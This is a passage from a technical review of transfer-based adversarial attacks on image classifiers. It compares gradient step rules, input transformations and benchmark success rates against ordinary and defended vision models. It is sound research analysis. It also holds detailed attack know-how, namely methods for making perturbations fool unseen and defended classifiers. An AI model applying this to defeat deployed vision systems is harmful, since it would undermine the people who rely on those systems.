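Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, argue that raw gradients do badly under an $L_\infty$ limit partly because of the clipping. Suppose that a strong gradient would carry a pixel value to three times the limit. PGD clips the value to the limit and forgets the rest, so a single weak gradient in the other direction pulls it back inside. Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), remembers the excess in a hidden perturbation $\delta$ that has no limit:

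$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \nabla J\big(x + \mathrm{clip}(\delta^t),\, y\big) .$$

RGD computes each gradient at the clipped image and clips the hidden perturbation again at the end. The pixel value in the example would therefore stay at the limit until later gradients had cancelled the whole excess.

When the hidden perturbation starts at zero, it equals $\alpha$ times the sum of all the gradients, and the final perturbation is that value clipped at $\pm\varepsilon$. With a very large $\alpha$, nearly every pixel value reaches the limit, so RGD gives almost the same result as one full sign step along the summed gradient. More of the magnitude is kept with a smaller $\alpha$, because only pixel values with a large summed gradient reach the limit. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 30,000 and higher because raw gradients are so small.

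In a seven-step white-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 86.9% of the pixel values ended at the limit with ordinary PGD, 59.1% with raw gradients and repeated clipping, and 70.6% with RGD. RGD was still slightly stronger than the other two, so an attack does not need to move as many pixel values as possible to the limit.

Yang and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why large changes to the perturbation help. For a network with one hidden layer, the theorem gives an upper bound on how much one step can increase the loss, and this bound grows with the size of the change. A larger change therefore allows a larger increase in loss but does not guarantee one.

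### Computing cost

All these rules use the input gradient, and most add very little computation beyond calculating it. In the table, $S$ is the number of gradient values the rule processes at once, and the last column assumes ten steps.

| Step rule | Extra work per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGNM, fixed norm | $O(S)$ | 10 |
| FGNM, K-th value | $O(S \log S)$ with a full sort | 10 |
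| Staircase | $O(S \log S)$ | 10 |
| S-FGRM | $O(S)$ | 130 |
| AI-FGTM | $O(S)$ and two stored totals | 10 |
| RGD | $O(S)$ and a stored hidden perturbation | 10 |

Han and colleagues say that sorting sharply slows down the staircase method, and they count avoiding it as an advantage of S-FGRM. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown negligible. For one 224 × 224 colour image, sorting takes about $S \log_2 S$, or 2.6 million, operations, while a single forward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications. Sorting is less efficient on graphics processors than these multiplications, so its share of the running time will be larger than its share of the operations, but the count still supports Zhang and colleagues' claim.

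An attack's running time depends much more on how many gradients it computes than on how it rescales them. S-FGRM's rescale function takes little compute, but with depth-first sampling the whole attack computes 13 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. In Zou and colleagues' tests, an attack based on MI-FGSM took 172.8 seconds to build 1,000 examples on Inception-v3, and the version with AI-FGTM's step rule took 170.6 seconds. A similar MI-FGSM attack that also computed gradients for several scaled copies of each image took 608.2 seconds.

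## How much does keeping the magnitude improve transfer?

Han and colleagues report a large gain for SMI-FGRM, which combines momentum with their sampling and rescaling. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SMI-FGRM fooled Inception-v4 on 82.0% of images and MI-FGSM on 44.3%. But SMI-FGRM averages 13 gradients at every step and MI-FGSM uses one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the step rule from that of the extra gradients.

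Sampling extra gradients can produce much of such a gain without rescaling. VMI-FGSM, which samples gradients at neighbouring points but still takes sign steps, beat MI-FGSM by 28 points on the same two networks.

### Rescaling with and without sampling

Han and colleagues added rescaling and sampling to I-FGSM one at a time to separate their effects. The averages below, calculated from their figures, cover four surrogates (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101), each tested on three ordinary and three adversarially trained victims.

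| Step rule | Sampling | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 (%) | Ordinary victims, average (%) | Adversarially trained victims, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | No | 21.7 | 23.8 | 5.7 |
| Rescaled | No | 31.4 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Sign | Yes | 43.9 | 48.9 | 26.3 |
| Rescaled | Yes | 60.3 | 63.0 | 36.3 |

Each rescaled attack is compared with a sign attack that computes the same number of gradients per step, which is one without sampling and 13 with it. On ordinary victims, rescaling adds 8.7 percentage points without sampling and 14.1 with it. Sampling has a larger effect, adding 25.1 points to the sign attack. The difference is greater on adversarially trained victims, where rescaling alone adds 2.9 points and sampling alone adds 20.6.

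Rescaling raises the success rate more when the attacker also samples, as we would expect if averaging removes errors in the small gradients. The gain is larger partly because a success rate near 50% is easier to change than one near 20%. If we compare odds (successes divided by failures), rescaling multiplies them by about 1.5 without sampling and 1.8 with it, so the two methods strengthen each other's effect only modestly.

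A more serious limitation is that none of these four attacks uses momentum, which needs no extra gradients. In the same paper, MI-FGSM, which does use momentum, averages 48.2% on the same ordinary victims. That is about as good as I-FGSM with sampling, and it takes a thirteenth as many gradients. An attacker would therefore want to know how much rescaling adds to an attack that already uses momentum.

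### What rescaling adds to momentum

Cheng and colleagues tested FGNM with and without momentum, using four surrogates and testing each on four ordinary and three adversarially trained victims. Every attack in the table computes ten gradients per image. The averages come from their figures, and the $L_2$ lengths are relative to I-FGSM's perturbation.

| Attack | Relative length | Ordinary victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
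|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.00 | 27.7 | 10.5 |
| Fixed-norm FGNM | 0.90 | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| K-th-value FGNM | 1.74 | 46.5 | 19.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.25 | 56.6 | 21.8 |
| Fixed-norm FGNM with momentum | 1.72 | 55.4 | 25.2 |
| K-th-value FGNM with momentum | 2.41 | 60.0 | 24.1 |

Without momentum, fixed-norm FGNM gains 9.9 points on ordinary victims although its perturbation is 10% shorter than I-FGSM's. The improvement must therefore come from the direction of the perturbation. The K-th-value form gains almost twice as much, but its perturbation is 74% longer than I-FGSM's, so part of its additional gain may be due to size. Cheng and colleagues also chose $K$ by comparing success rates on the victims, which favours this form. (For adversarially trained victims they used a larger $K$ and therefore shorter steps than the table's lengths imply.)

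Keeping the magnitude improves transfer much less when the attack uses momentum. The fixed-norm form does 1.2 points worse than MI-FGSM on ordinary victims and 3.3 points better on adversarially trained ones. The K-th-value form does 3.4 points better on ordinary victims and 2.3 points better on adversarially trained ones. By comparison, adding momentum to I-FGSM without any rescaling gains 28.9 points on ordinary victims.

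The staircase method follows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues built untargeted examples on each of four surrogates and tested them on eight other networks, three of them adversarially trained. The staircase raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 24.1% to 33.2%, but MI-FGSM's only from 45.0% to 46.8%. The success rate of PI-FGSM, which spreads the part of a step that would exceed the limit over neighbouring pixels, rose from 44.7% to 51.5%. The paper's average gain of 8.2 points is much higher than the gain for MI-FGSM because it covers six attacks, three of which also transform the image.

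The two papers give different explanations for the weak result with momentum. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which momentum makes more common. At the tenth step, 7.6% of the pixel values would exceed the limit with the K-th-value form, about half the share for the fixed-norm form. The K-th-value form also transfers better to ordinary victims. But its perturbation is longer, and longer steps normally lead to more clipping, so these figures are hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' account of how $K$ works. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with momentum, the step directions vary too little for the weights to make much difference.

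A simpler explanation is that MI-FGSM already uses the magnitudes when it adds up the gradients. I-FGSM gives a pixel's gradient the same weight at every step, however small it is. Rescaling and momentum both correct this, so rescaling would add little to an attack that already has momentum. If so, the magnitude is more useful for deciding which way a pixel should move than for deciding how far.

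### The effect of longer steps

In S-FGRM, the factor $c$ sets the range of the weights. With $c = 2$, the average weight is about 1, so the steps are on average about as long as sign steps. With $c = 5$, the steps are about two and a half times as long. Han and colleagues tested values of $c$ from 2 to 5 with momentum and a combination of input transformations.

The paper is inconsistent about whether these attacks also used sampling. The text gives the number of samples as 12, but the labels in the table lack the letter that marks sampling elsewhere. The scores suggest that the attacks did not use sampling. With $c = 2$ and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception-v4 on 86.2% of images, whereas the version with sampling reached 93.3% in another table. The sign attack scored 83.3% in the same comparison, close to the 84.0% it scored without sampling in the other table.

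The first two result columns below are for examples built on Inception-v3. The averages cover all four surrogates and are calculated from Han and colleagues' figures.

| Step rule | Inception-v4 (%) | One adversarially trained network (%) | Ordinary victims, average (%) | Adversarially trained victims, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 83.3 | 64.7 | 81.9 | 65.6 |
| Staircase | 85.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 69.7 |
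| S-FGRM rule, $c = 2$ | 86.2 | 67.5 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| S-FGRM rule, $c = 3$ | 86.2 | 62.6 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| S-FGRM rule, $c = 4$ | 86.3 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 60.8 |
| S-FGRM rule, $c = 5$ | 87.2 | 54.7 | 85.8 | 57.6 |

A larger $c$ slightly improves transfer to ordinary victims but greatly reduces it to adversarially trained ones. At $c = 3$, the rescaled attack already does worse than the sign attack on the adversarially trained victims. The best $c$ therefore depends on the victim, which the attacker doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues' choice of $K$ reflects the same trade-off.

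Step length is a more likely cause of this drop than rescaling. If the gradients are normally distributed and stay the same for ten steps, about 60% of the pixel values reach the limit with $c = 2$ and about 91% with $c = 5$. The finished perturbation with $c = 5$ is therefore close to the one that sign steps would produce, yet the attack's success rate on adversarially trained victims averages 8.0 points lower than that of ordinary sign steps. Running the sign attack with steps two and a half times as long would show whether its success rate drops in the same way.

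At $c = 2$, the S-FGRM rule and the staircase do about equally well, and each beats the sign by 2 to 4 points. Even this gain is uncertain, because the sign attack scores higher in another table of the same paper, apparently with the same settings. There it averages 83.4% on ordinary victims and 67.5% on adversarially trained ones, which reduces the S-FGRM rule's gains to 1.1 and 1.4 points, less than half as much. The transformations are partly random, so results can differ between runs, and confirming a gain this small would take several runs.

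### Targeted attacks

Targeted examples transfer much less often, so even a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues built targeted examples jointly on three networks and tested them on a fourth, taking 20 steps of 0.8 with the usual budget of 16. They held out each of the four networks in turn and averaged the results. The staircase raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 0.8% to 2.8%, of MI-FGSM from 3.6% to 3.8% and of PI-FGSM from 14.4% to 19.8%. In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, success rates averaged 0.6% for I-FGSM, 3.2% for fixed-norm FGNM and 6.1% for K-th-value FGNM. Both groups found much larger absolute gains when they added input transformations.

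The staircase again adds little when the attack uses momentum. FGNM's results are mixed for targeted attacks that combine momentum with transformations. The fixed-norm form raised the success rate from 9.2% to 15.1% on one adversarially trained victim model but lowered it from 4.4% to 4.3% on another.

The staircase did help momentum in a white-box test, in which Zhang and colleagues attacked three robust networks using each network's own gradients. These networks filter noise out of their internal features. The staircase raised the average targeted success rate from 10.1% to 19.9% for I-FGSM and from 5.7% to 12.0% for MI-FGSM. Rescaling evidently makes it easier to reach a chosen label on a network that is hard to fool. This can't explain the gain in transfer from ordinary surrogates, because I-FGSM had already reached the chosen label on the combined surrogate for almost every image.

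### Alignment with the victim's gradient

Both papers argue that a sign step points too far from the surrogate's gradient, but the direction that matters for transfer is the victim's gradient. Zhang and colleagues built examples on three of four networks and compared the direction of the steps with the gradient of the fourth, the victim. On average, the cosine with the victim's gradient was 37.8% higher for the staircase steps than for the sign steps.

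This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the steps were calculated without using the victim. Both step rules are also tested on the same victims, so differences in the size of the victims' gradients shouldn't distort the comparison. In their digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues found that the perturbations built on the surrogate and on the victim were more similar when the two models' gradients were better aligned, but they were comparing pairs of models, not step rules.

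We can check whether the increase is about as large as we would expect. Let $u$ be the direction of the step, $g$ the surrogate's gradient and $g'$ the victim's. If the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $g$ has nothing to do with $g'$, then

$$\cos(u, g') = \cos(u, g)\,\cos(g, g') .$$

With Zhang and colleagues' cosines of 0.64 for the sign and 0.84 for the staircase, the formula predicts an increase of 31%. The measured increase was 37.8%, so following the surrogate's gradient more closely can explain most of the improvement without any special property of the staircase weights.

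By the same formula, a step exactly along the surrogate's gradient would increase the cosine by 56%. Zhang and colleagues expected such a step to overfit. Fixed-norm FGNM is a rough test of this, because its perturbations have a cosine of about 0.98 with the surrogate's gradient. Both papers used the same four surrogates and the same three adversarially trained victims, and their I-FGSM results on these victims are nearly identical (10.6% and 10.5%). Fixed-norm FGNM averaged 19.0% on these victims, and the staircase averaged 16.2%. On the 12 pairs of ordinary networks that both papers tested, the staircase was slightly ahead, with 40.7% compared with 39.2%. In these comparisons, following the gradient almost exactly did not clearly reduce transfer.

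The alignment test compared only I-FGSM with its staircase version. Neither uses momentum, and rescaling improves transfer most when there is no momentum. Repeating the test with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, would be more informative. If the staircase version raised the cosine by a similar amount there but hardly improved transfer, the alignment of single steps would be a poor guide to how well the finished perturbation transfers.

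### The rescaling methods in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The gradient count for AdaMSI-FGM is based on an assumed one gradient per step, since the benchmark's description includes no sampling.

| Attack | Momentum | Gradients per image | Published average, 13 models (%) | Average of the 12 unseen models (%) |
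|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (sign) | No | 10 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| Staircase | No | 10 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| AI-FGTM | Yes | 10 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| MI-FGSM (sign) | Yes | 10 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Yes | 10 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| VMI-FGSM (sign) | Yes | 210 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| S-FGRM with momentum | Yes | 130 | 53.9 | 50.1 |

Without momentum, the staircase improves on the sign by 4.0 points on unseen models, less than half of its gain in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Most of the improvement is on convolutional networks. For example, it is 9.1 points on VGG-16 but only 2.0 on ViT, which is a transformer. The staircase still does worse than MI-FGSM, which takes the same amount of computation. The benchmark's table does not include FGNM, RGD, or a staircase attack with momentum.

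Among the attacks that compute ten gradients and use momentum, the largest difference from MI-FGSM is about 2 points. MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline for AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM than VMI-FGSM, which computes 21 times as many gradients and was published after AI-FGTM. Wang and colleagues criticise both attacks for failing to beat VMI-FGSM and see this as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

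AI-FGTM's result also depends on the size of its perturbation. Zou and colleagues found that many accumulated gradient values lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in the first three steps. The sign function would move all these pixels by a full step, but tanh turns 0.5 into 0.46, so they move less than half as far. In their tests, AI-FGTM's step rule reduced the average change per pixel value by about a quarter. If the same holds in the benchmark, AI-FGTM loses about 2 points of transfer for that reduction, which might be worthwhile for an attacker who wants a less visible change.

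S-FGRM with momentum beats VMI-FGSM by 1.3 points on unseen models while using fewer gradients. The lead comes mostly from convolutional victims, where S-FGRM averages 71.9% and VMI-FGSM 65.0%. On the four vision transformers, VMI-FGSM leads by 46.7% to 41.9%. This reversal matters because Han and colleagues built and tested their examples only on convolutional networks. The benchmark's formula also differs from the original method, so the result may understate how well S-FGRM can perform.

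How an attack samples can matter more than its step rule. GRA, which takes sign steps, beats S-FGRM by 15.3 points on the unseen models, using about 1.6 times as many gradients.

### An equal-cost comparison

To measure what the magnitude adds, a researcher could take one attack with momentum and sampling, fix the number of gradients at, say, 13 per step, and change only the step rule. The test would compare the sign, the staircase, both forms of FGNM and the S-FGRM rule on the same images, surrogates and random noise. The researcher would have to choose the step size for each rule separately, using victim models that are not in the final test. Otherwise a rule could win because its steps are longer, which may explain part of the K-th-value form's lead.

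When visibility matters as well as the $L_\infty$ limit, the attacks should also be compared at the same $L_2$ length. A shorter $L_2$ length is no advantage in itself if only the $L_\infty$ limit matters, since attackers can then use as much of the budget as they like. Fixed-norm FGNM with momentum produces perturbations 24% shorter than those of MI-FGSM, so lowering MI-FGSM's budget from 16 to about 12 would make the lengths roughly equal. FGNM would probably transfer better in that comparison, since its shorter perturbations already transfer almost as well to ordinary victims and better to adversarially trained ones.

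Han and colleagues came closest to the first comparison when they ran sign and rescaled steps with the same momentum, sampling and input transformations. The success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 was 91.9% for the sign attack and 93.3% for the rescaled attack. Rates this high leave little room for a difference, and Han and colleagues don't report the same comparison without transformations.

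Yang and colleagues also held the number of gradients constant when they tested RGD, which uses raw gradients and keeps track of movement beyond the limit. They built examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 in ten steps and compared RGD with two versions of PGD, one using sign steps and the other using raw gradients. All three had similar success on the surrogate, but RGD transferred best. It improved the success rate by at least 5% on most ordinary victims and by about 3% on robust ones with a budget of 16/255. PGD with raw gradients also beat PGD with sign steps on robust victims, so the magnitude seems to help there even without the hidden perturbation.

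However, PGD has no momentum, whereas RGD's hidden perturbation adds up past gradients much as MI-FGSM does. RGD may therefore outperform PGD mostly by accumulating past gradients rather than by moving pixels different distances. Adding MI-FGSM to the test would separate the two explanations.

Such a test also needs enough data to detect a small effect. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing every rule on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference between rules, but detecting a gain of 1 to 3 points would still require several random seeds and many pairs of networks, including vision transformers.

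## What do input transformations add?

Neighbourhood sampling adds random noise to the image before the attacker computes a gradient. An input transformation changes the image in a more structured way, for instance by resizing it, darkening it or rearranging its parts. Most attacks of this kind feed the resulting gradient into MI-FGSM, so they still end with a sign step.

### Averaging over altered copies

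Let $T$ be a transformation chosen at random. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(T(x+\delta),\,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

No attacker can average over every possible $T$, so the usual approach is to draw a few copies at each step. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), for example, averages the loss over $N$ altered copies and then takes an MI-FGSM step. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients:

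$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(T_k(x),\,y) .$$

The attack computes each gradient with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image. If a copy is shifted three pixels to the right, backpropagation shifts its gradient three pixels back to the left, so the gradients from all the copies line up before the attack averages them.

As with neighbourhood sampling, averaging gradients over transformed copies shrinks the surrogate-specific component if that component differs from copy to copy. Small geometric changes plausibly make it differ. Nearly every network will still classify a slightly shrunken image of a dog as a dog, but resizing moves the dog's features relative to the grid on which the surrogate applies its filters, which changes the fine detail of the gradient.

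We can also treat the transformation $T$ as part of the network. The surrogate with $T$ in front of it is a new classifier with the same weights but different gradients. Averaging over transformations therefore resembles averaging over several surrogate models, without having to train them. The resemblance is limited because all the copies share one set of weights, so averaging doesn't remove peculiarities of the surrogate that persist under every transformation.

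### The main transformations

The diverse inputs method (DIM) was the first of these attacks. At each step, with probability $p$, it resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), a higher $p$ raises success on unseen models and lowers it on the surrogate, because the attack then uses the original image less often. In the paper's tests, resizing with padding transferred better than rotating or flipping the image. DIM uses only one copy of the image per step, so it computes no more gradients than MI-FGSM, and the momentum averages the gradients of differently transformed copies across steps.

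The translation-invariant method (TIM) starts from the idea of averaging over shifted copies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, state the premise behind such attacks: the position of an object does not affect how a network classifies it. To avoid computing a gradient for every shift, TIM computes one gradient $g$ at the unshifted image and blurs it:

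$$\hat g = W * g .$$

Here $W$ is a Gaussian kernel, a small grid of weights that are largest in the centre, and $*$ is convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. The average over shifts reduces to this blur if the gradient at a shifted image is the same, pixel for pixel, as at the original. But if a network's loss didn't change with the object's position, its gradient would move with the object, and moving each gradient back would give $g$ again, with no blur. TIM is therefore better understood as a filter that removes fine detail from the gradient.

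Lin and colleagues introduced the scale-invariant method (SIM) in the same paper as NI-FGSM. SIM usually makes five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and averages their gradients. Admix adds a faint copy of an image from another category but keeps the original label, so the attack has to work despite the added image.

The spectrum simulation method (SSM) uses a discrete cosine transform to express the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). It then randomly changes the strength of each pattern with Gaussian noise and converts the result back into pixels.

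Newer attacks change different parts of the image in different ways. The structure invariant attack (SIA) splits the image into blocks and applies a separate random transformation to each. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges and rotates the blocks. These attacks can produce far more varied copies than one change to the whole image. For example, just four blocks can be arranged in 24 ways before any rotation.

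Learning to transform (L2T) also changes which transformations it uses as the attack proceeds. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) gives each of $M$ candidate operations a probability. At every step, the attack

1. draws $L$ sequences of $K$ operations, where the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its operations,
2. transforms the image with each sequence and updates the adversarial example,
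3. recomputes the probabilities, using a one-step approximation to the best ones.

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* hypothesises that the best transformation changes from one step of the attack to the next, and that a fixed choice therefore limits the attack. But an attacker without access to the victim model can only judge transformations by their effect on the surrogate model.

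### Scores in the 2026 benchmark

The table lists Wang and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is calculated from their figures. OPS combines random transformations with random noise.

| Attack | What it changes | On the surrogate (%) | Published average, 13 models (%) | Average of the 12 unseen models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 99.9 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
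| TIM | Blurs the gradient | 97.8 | 38.8 | 33.9 |
| SIM | Brightness | 100.0 | 47.9 | 43.5 |
| DIM | Size and position | 98.7 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Admix | Adds another image | 100.0 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| SSM | Frequencies | 98.0 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| SIA | Each block separately | 99.4 | 71.1 | 68.8 |
| BSR | Order and rotation of blocks | 99.0 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| L2T | Learned combinations | 99.5 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
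| OPS | Random combinations and noise | 99.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

DIM gains 12.5 percentage points over MI-FGSM on unseen models when each method computes ten gradients. None of the rescaled steps in the benchmark gains nearly as much with the same number of gradient computations.

Averaging several copies per step adds much more. DEM, a variant of DIM that averages the gradients of several copies resized by different factors, reaches 65.5% on the unseen models. Wang and colleagues point out that several later attacks also use multiple copies but don't beat DEM. SIM and Admix score well below it.

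TIM does worse than MI-FGSM on the seven ordinary victims (31.1% compared with 34.3%) but better on the five defended ones (37.7% compared with 31.5%). Most of that gain comes from DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image. It misclassifies 32.3% of the TIM examples but only 13.3% of the MI-FGSM examples. TIM blurs the gradient, which makes neighbouring pixels move in the same direction more often, and such coarse patterns are probably harder to remove than fine noise.

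DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, is the only transformation attack in the benchmark that fools some victims more often than it fools the surrogate. It succeeds on 92.6% of images against the surrogate, ResNet-50, but on 98.7% against VGG-16 and 97.7% against MobileNet-v2. If poor transfer comes from overfitting to the surrogate, DeCoWA largely avoids that overfitting, at least for convolutional victims. It succeeds on only 59.8% of images against ViT.

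The ranked attacks use different amounts of computation because they differ in how many copies of the input they use. The steady rise from SIM to L2T may therefore reflect more gradient computations as well as better transformations. Wang and colleagues give each attack's detailed settings only in their published software.

### How many gradients does OPS use?

OPS, short for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization, beats L2T by 15.9 points on the unseen models. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, describe it as "model augmentation", since each transformation turns the surrogate into a slightly different model. Each of its $T$ steps works as follows:

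1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw $N_e$ random perturbations from neighbourhoods of several sizes and add each to the image.
3. For each noisy image, draw $N_p$ transformations and compute the gradient through each one.
4. Average all the gradients and take an MI-FGSM step.

The transformations include common data augmentations, SIM's brightness scaling and DIM's resizing with padding. OPS also chains them together, sampling equally from each allowed chain length so that long chains don't outnumber short ones.

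The number of gradients per image is

$$T\,(N_p N_e + 1) .$$

Over ten steps, the attack computes 20 gradients with one perturbation and one transformation, 1,010 with ten of each, and 9,010 with 30 of each, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues plot. VMI-FGSM computes 210. Without knowing $N_p$ and $N_e$ for the benchmark run, we can't tell how much of the 91.2% comes from computing more gradients.

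Computing more gradients eventually adds little to the attack's success rate. Guo and colleagues plot success rate against running time for adversarial examples built on a ResNet-18 and tested on ViT. They label five OPS results, which range from 71.2% to 76.3%. If these belong to the five settings that use the most gradients, as their order suggests, then going from 1,010 gradients to 9,010 adds only about 5 percentage points.

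The theory behind OPS doesn't explain its lead. It measures the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss on ordinary images:

$$d(h_1, h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)| .$$

This measure compares only average loss, so any two accurate classifiers are close together, including the victim and the surrogate. Two networks can be at distance zero and still have unrelated gradients, in which case adversarial examples don't transfer between them. The argument shows that the victim and the altered surrogates belong to the same large set of accurate models, but not that sampling some of these models is a good way to imitate the others.

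The benchmark scores suggest that the combination of noise and transformations matters. OPS gains most over L2T on DiffPure (88.9% vs 42.1%), randomised smoothing (69.4% vs 39.6%) and ViT (90.6% vs 63.2%). DiffPure and randomised smoothing both add noise to the image, so an example that already works on noisy, transformed copies should be more likely to work against them. Noise alone isn't enough, since GRA, which samples neighbours without transforming them, reaches only 41.3% on DiffPure and 43.1% on randomised smoothing. Running OPS with only noise, only transformations and both, with the same number of gradients each time, would show how much each contributes.

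OPS still has limited success against an adversarially trained model. The model misclassifies 60.9% of the OPS examples, but it misclassifies about 40% of examples under even the weakest attacks.

### Does the step rule still matter?

Han and colleagues tested their rescaled step together with DIM, TIM and SIM. All the attacks in the table use momentum and these three transformations. The averages are calculated from their figures and cover four surrogates, each tested on three ordinary and three adversarially trained victims.

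| Step rule | Sampling | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 (%) | Ordinary victims, average (%) | Adversarially trained victims, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | None | 84.0 | 83.4 | 67.5 |
| Sign | 20 independent neighbours | 86.9 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Sign | Chain of 12 neighbours | 91.9 | 89.0 | 84.3 |
| Rescaled | Chain of 12 neighbours | 93.3 | 90.9 | 86.4 |

Only the last two rows isolate the step rule. Rescaling adds 1.9 points on ordinary victims and 2.1 on adversarially trained ones. These gains are small but consistent, as the rescaled attack does better on 23 of the 24 pairs of networks. The pairs aren't independent, though, because each surrogate's examples are tested on six victims. With NI-FGSM in place of MI-FGSM, rescaling adds about 1 point on ordinary victims and 2 on adversarially trained ones.

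The chain of neighbours adds 5.6 and 16.8 points to the sign attack, but requires much more computation. SIM already needs five gradients per step. If the attack uses all five brightness levels at each of the 13 points in the chain, it computes 650 gradients per image instead of 50.

The attacker's sampling method also matters more than the step rule, at least on ordinary victims. Independent Gaussian neighbours improve the average by 16 points on adversarially trained victims but don't improve it on ordinary ones. The chain of 12 helps on both, though perhaps only because it reaches further from the image.

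Rescaling probably adds so little here for two reasons. First, 89% of the examples already succeed, so few failures remain, and rescaling removes about a sixth of them. Second, averaging over copies already uses the gradients' magnitudes, as momentum does.

The decaying steps of Tao and colleagues give a similar result with OPS. They raise the success rate of OPS examples made on ResNet-50 from 98.0% to 98.9% on VGG-16, from 88.8% to 89.3% on ViT and from 58.3% to 58.5% on an adversarially trained model. They help MI-FGSM without transformations far more on VGG-16, raising its success rate from 59.4% to 67.2%. Since the modified attacks also take longer steps, even the small gains with OPS may not come from keeping the gradient's magnitude.

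### When resizing makes transfer worse

Many attackers now add resizing by default. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that it improves transfer from ordinary surrogates but reduces transfer from adversarially trained ones. They used MI-FGSM to build examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on one ResNet-50 of each kind, with a budget of 16/255. They ran the attack with and without DIM's resizing and padding, which shrank images to no less than 90% of their original width. Averaged over four ordinary victims (Inception-v3, ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt), resizing raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for the adversarially trained one. Both effects appeared on every victim, and chance in the choice of images could not explain any of the eight differences.

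As the probability of resizing increased from 0 to 1, one curve rose and the other fell. The adversarially trained surrogate was still better at every setting.

To see how much robustness it takes to reverse the effect, Jiang and Chen crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-50s that differed only in the $L_\infty$ budget of their adversarial training, then tested the examples on Swin.

| Budget in adversarial training | Without resizing (%) | With resizing (%) | Difference (points) |
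|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

When the surrogate had even the weakest adversarial training, resizing lowered the success rate on Swin instead of raising it. On a second victim, ViT, the harm was clear only at training budgets of 2/255 and above. The first two rows of the table also show that slightly robust training more than doubled the success rate without any transformation, which agrees with Springer and colleagues. For the victim in those rows, choosing a better surrogate raised the success rate far more than resizing did.

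Resizing causes most of the loss on adversarially trained surrogates. When Jiang and Chen separated it from the shift that random padding causes, resizing lowered these surrogates' results by 9.7 points and shifting by 2.3. On ordinary surrogates, resizing raised results by 4.4 points and shifting by 8.5. TIM's blur lowered a robust surrogate's results even more, by 18.4 points.

Jiang and Chen also added resizing to ten attacks, including VMI-FGSM, Admix, SIA and BSR. Resizing lowered the success rate on Swin for all ten attacks with the robust surrogate and raised it for nine with the ordinary one. This is weaker evidence, because only four of the ten effects on each surrogate were clearly different from zero. The size of the effect also depends on the software. For MI-FGSM on the ordinary surrogate, resizing gained 13.2 points on Swin in the main experiment but only 0.2 points in this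 one, which used a different library with other defaults for the number and size of the steps. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which comes from that second library, DIM beats MI-FGSM on Swin by 17.2 points.

The effect is also much smaller on small images. On CIFAR-10, resizing the image half of the time raised attack success by 2 to 4 points for ordinary surrogates and lowered it by about 4 points for two robust ones. On CIFAR-100, it changed success by at most 1.5 points, but the victims were all robust, so image size may not explain the small change there.

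### Noise, bias and the agreement of signs

Jiang and Chen explain the reversal as a trade-off. Averaging over resized copies removes noise from the gradient, but resizing also blurs the image slightly and changes the gradient's direction. An ordinary network has a noisy gradient, so the averaging helps more than the resizing hurts. A robust network's gradient hardly changes between neighbouring images, so there is little noise to remove.

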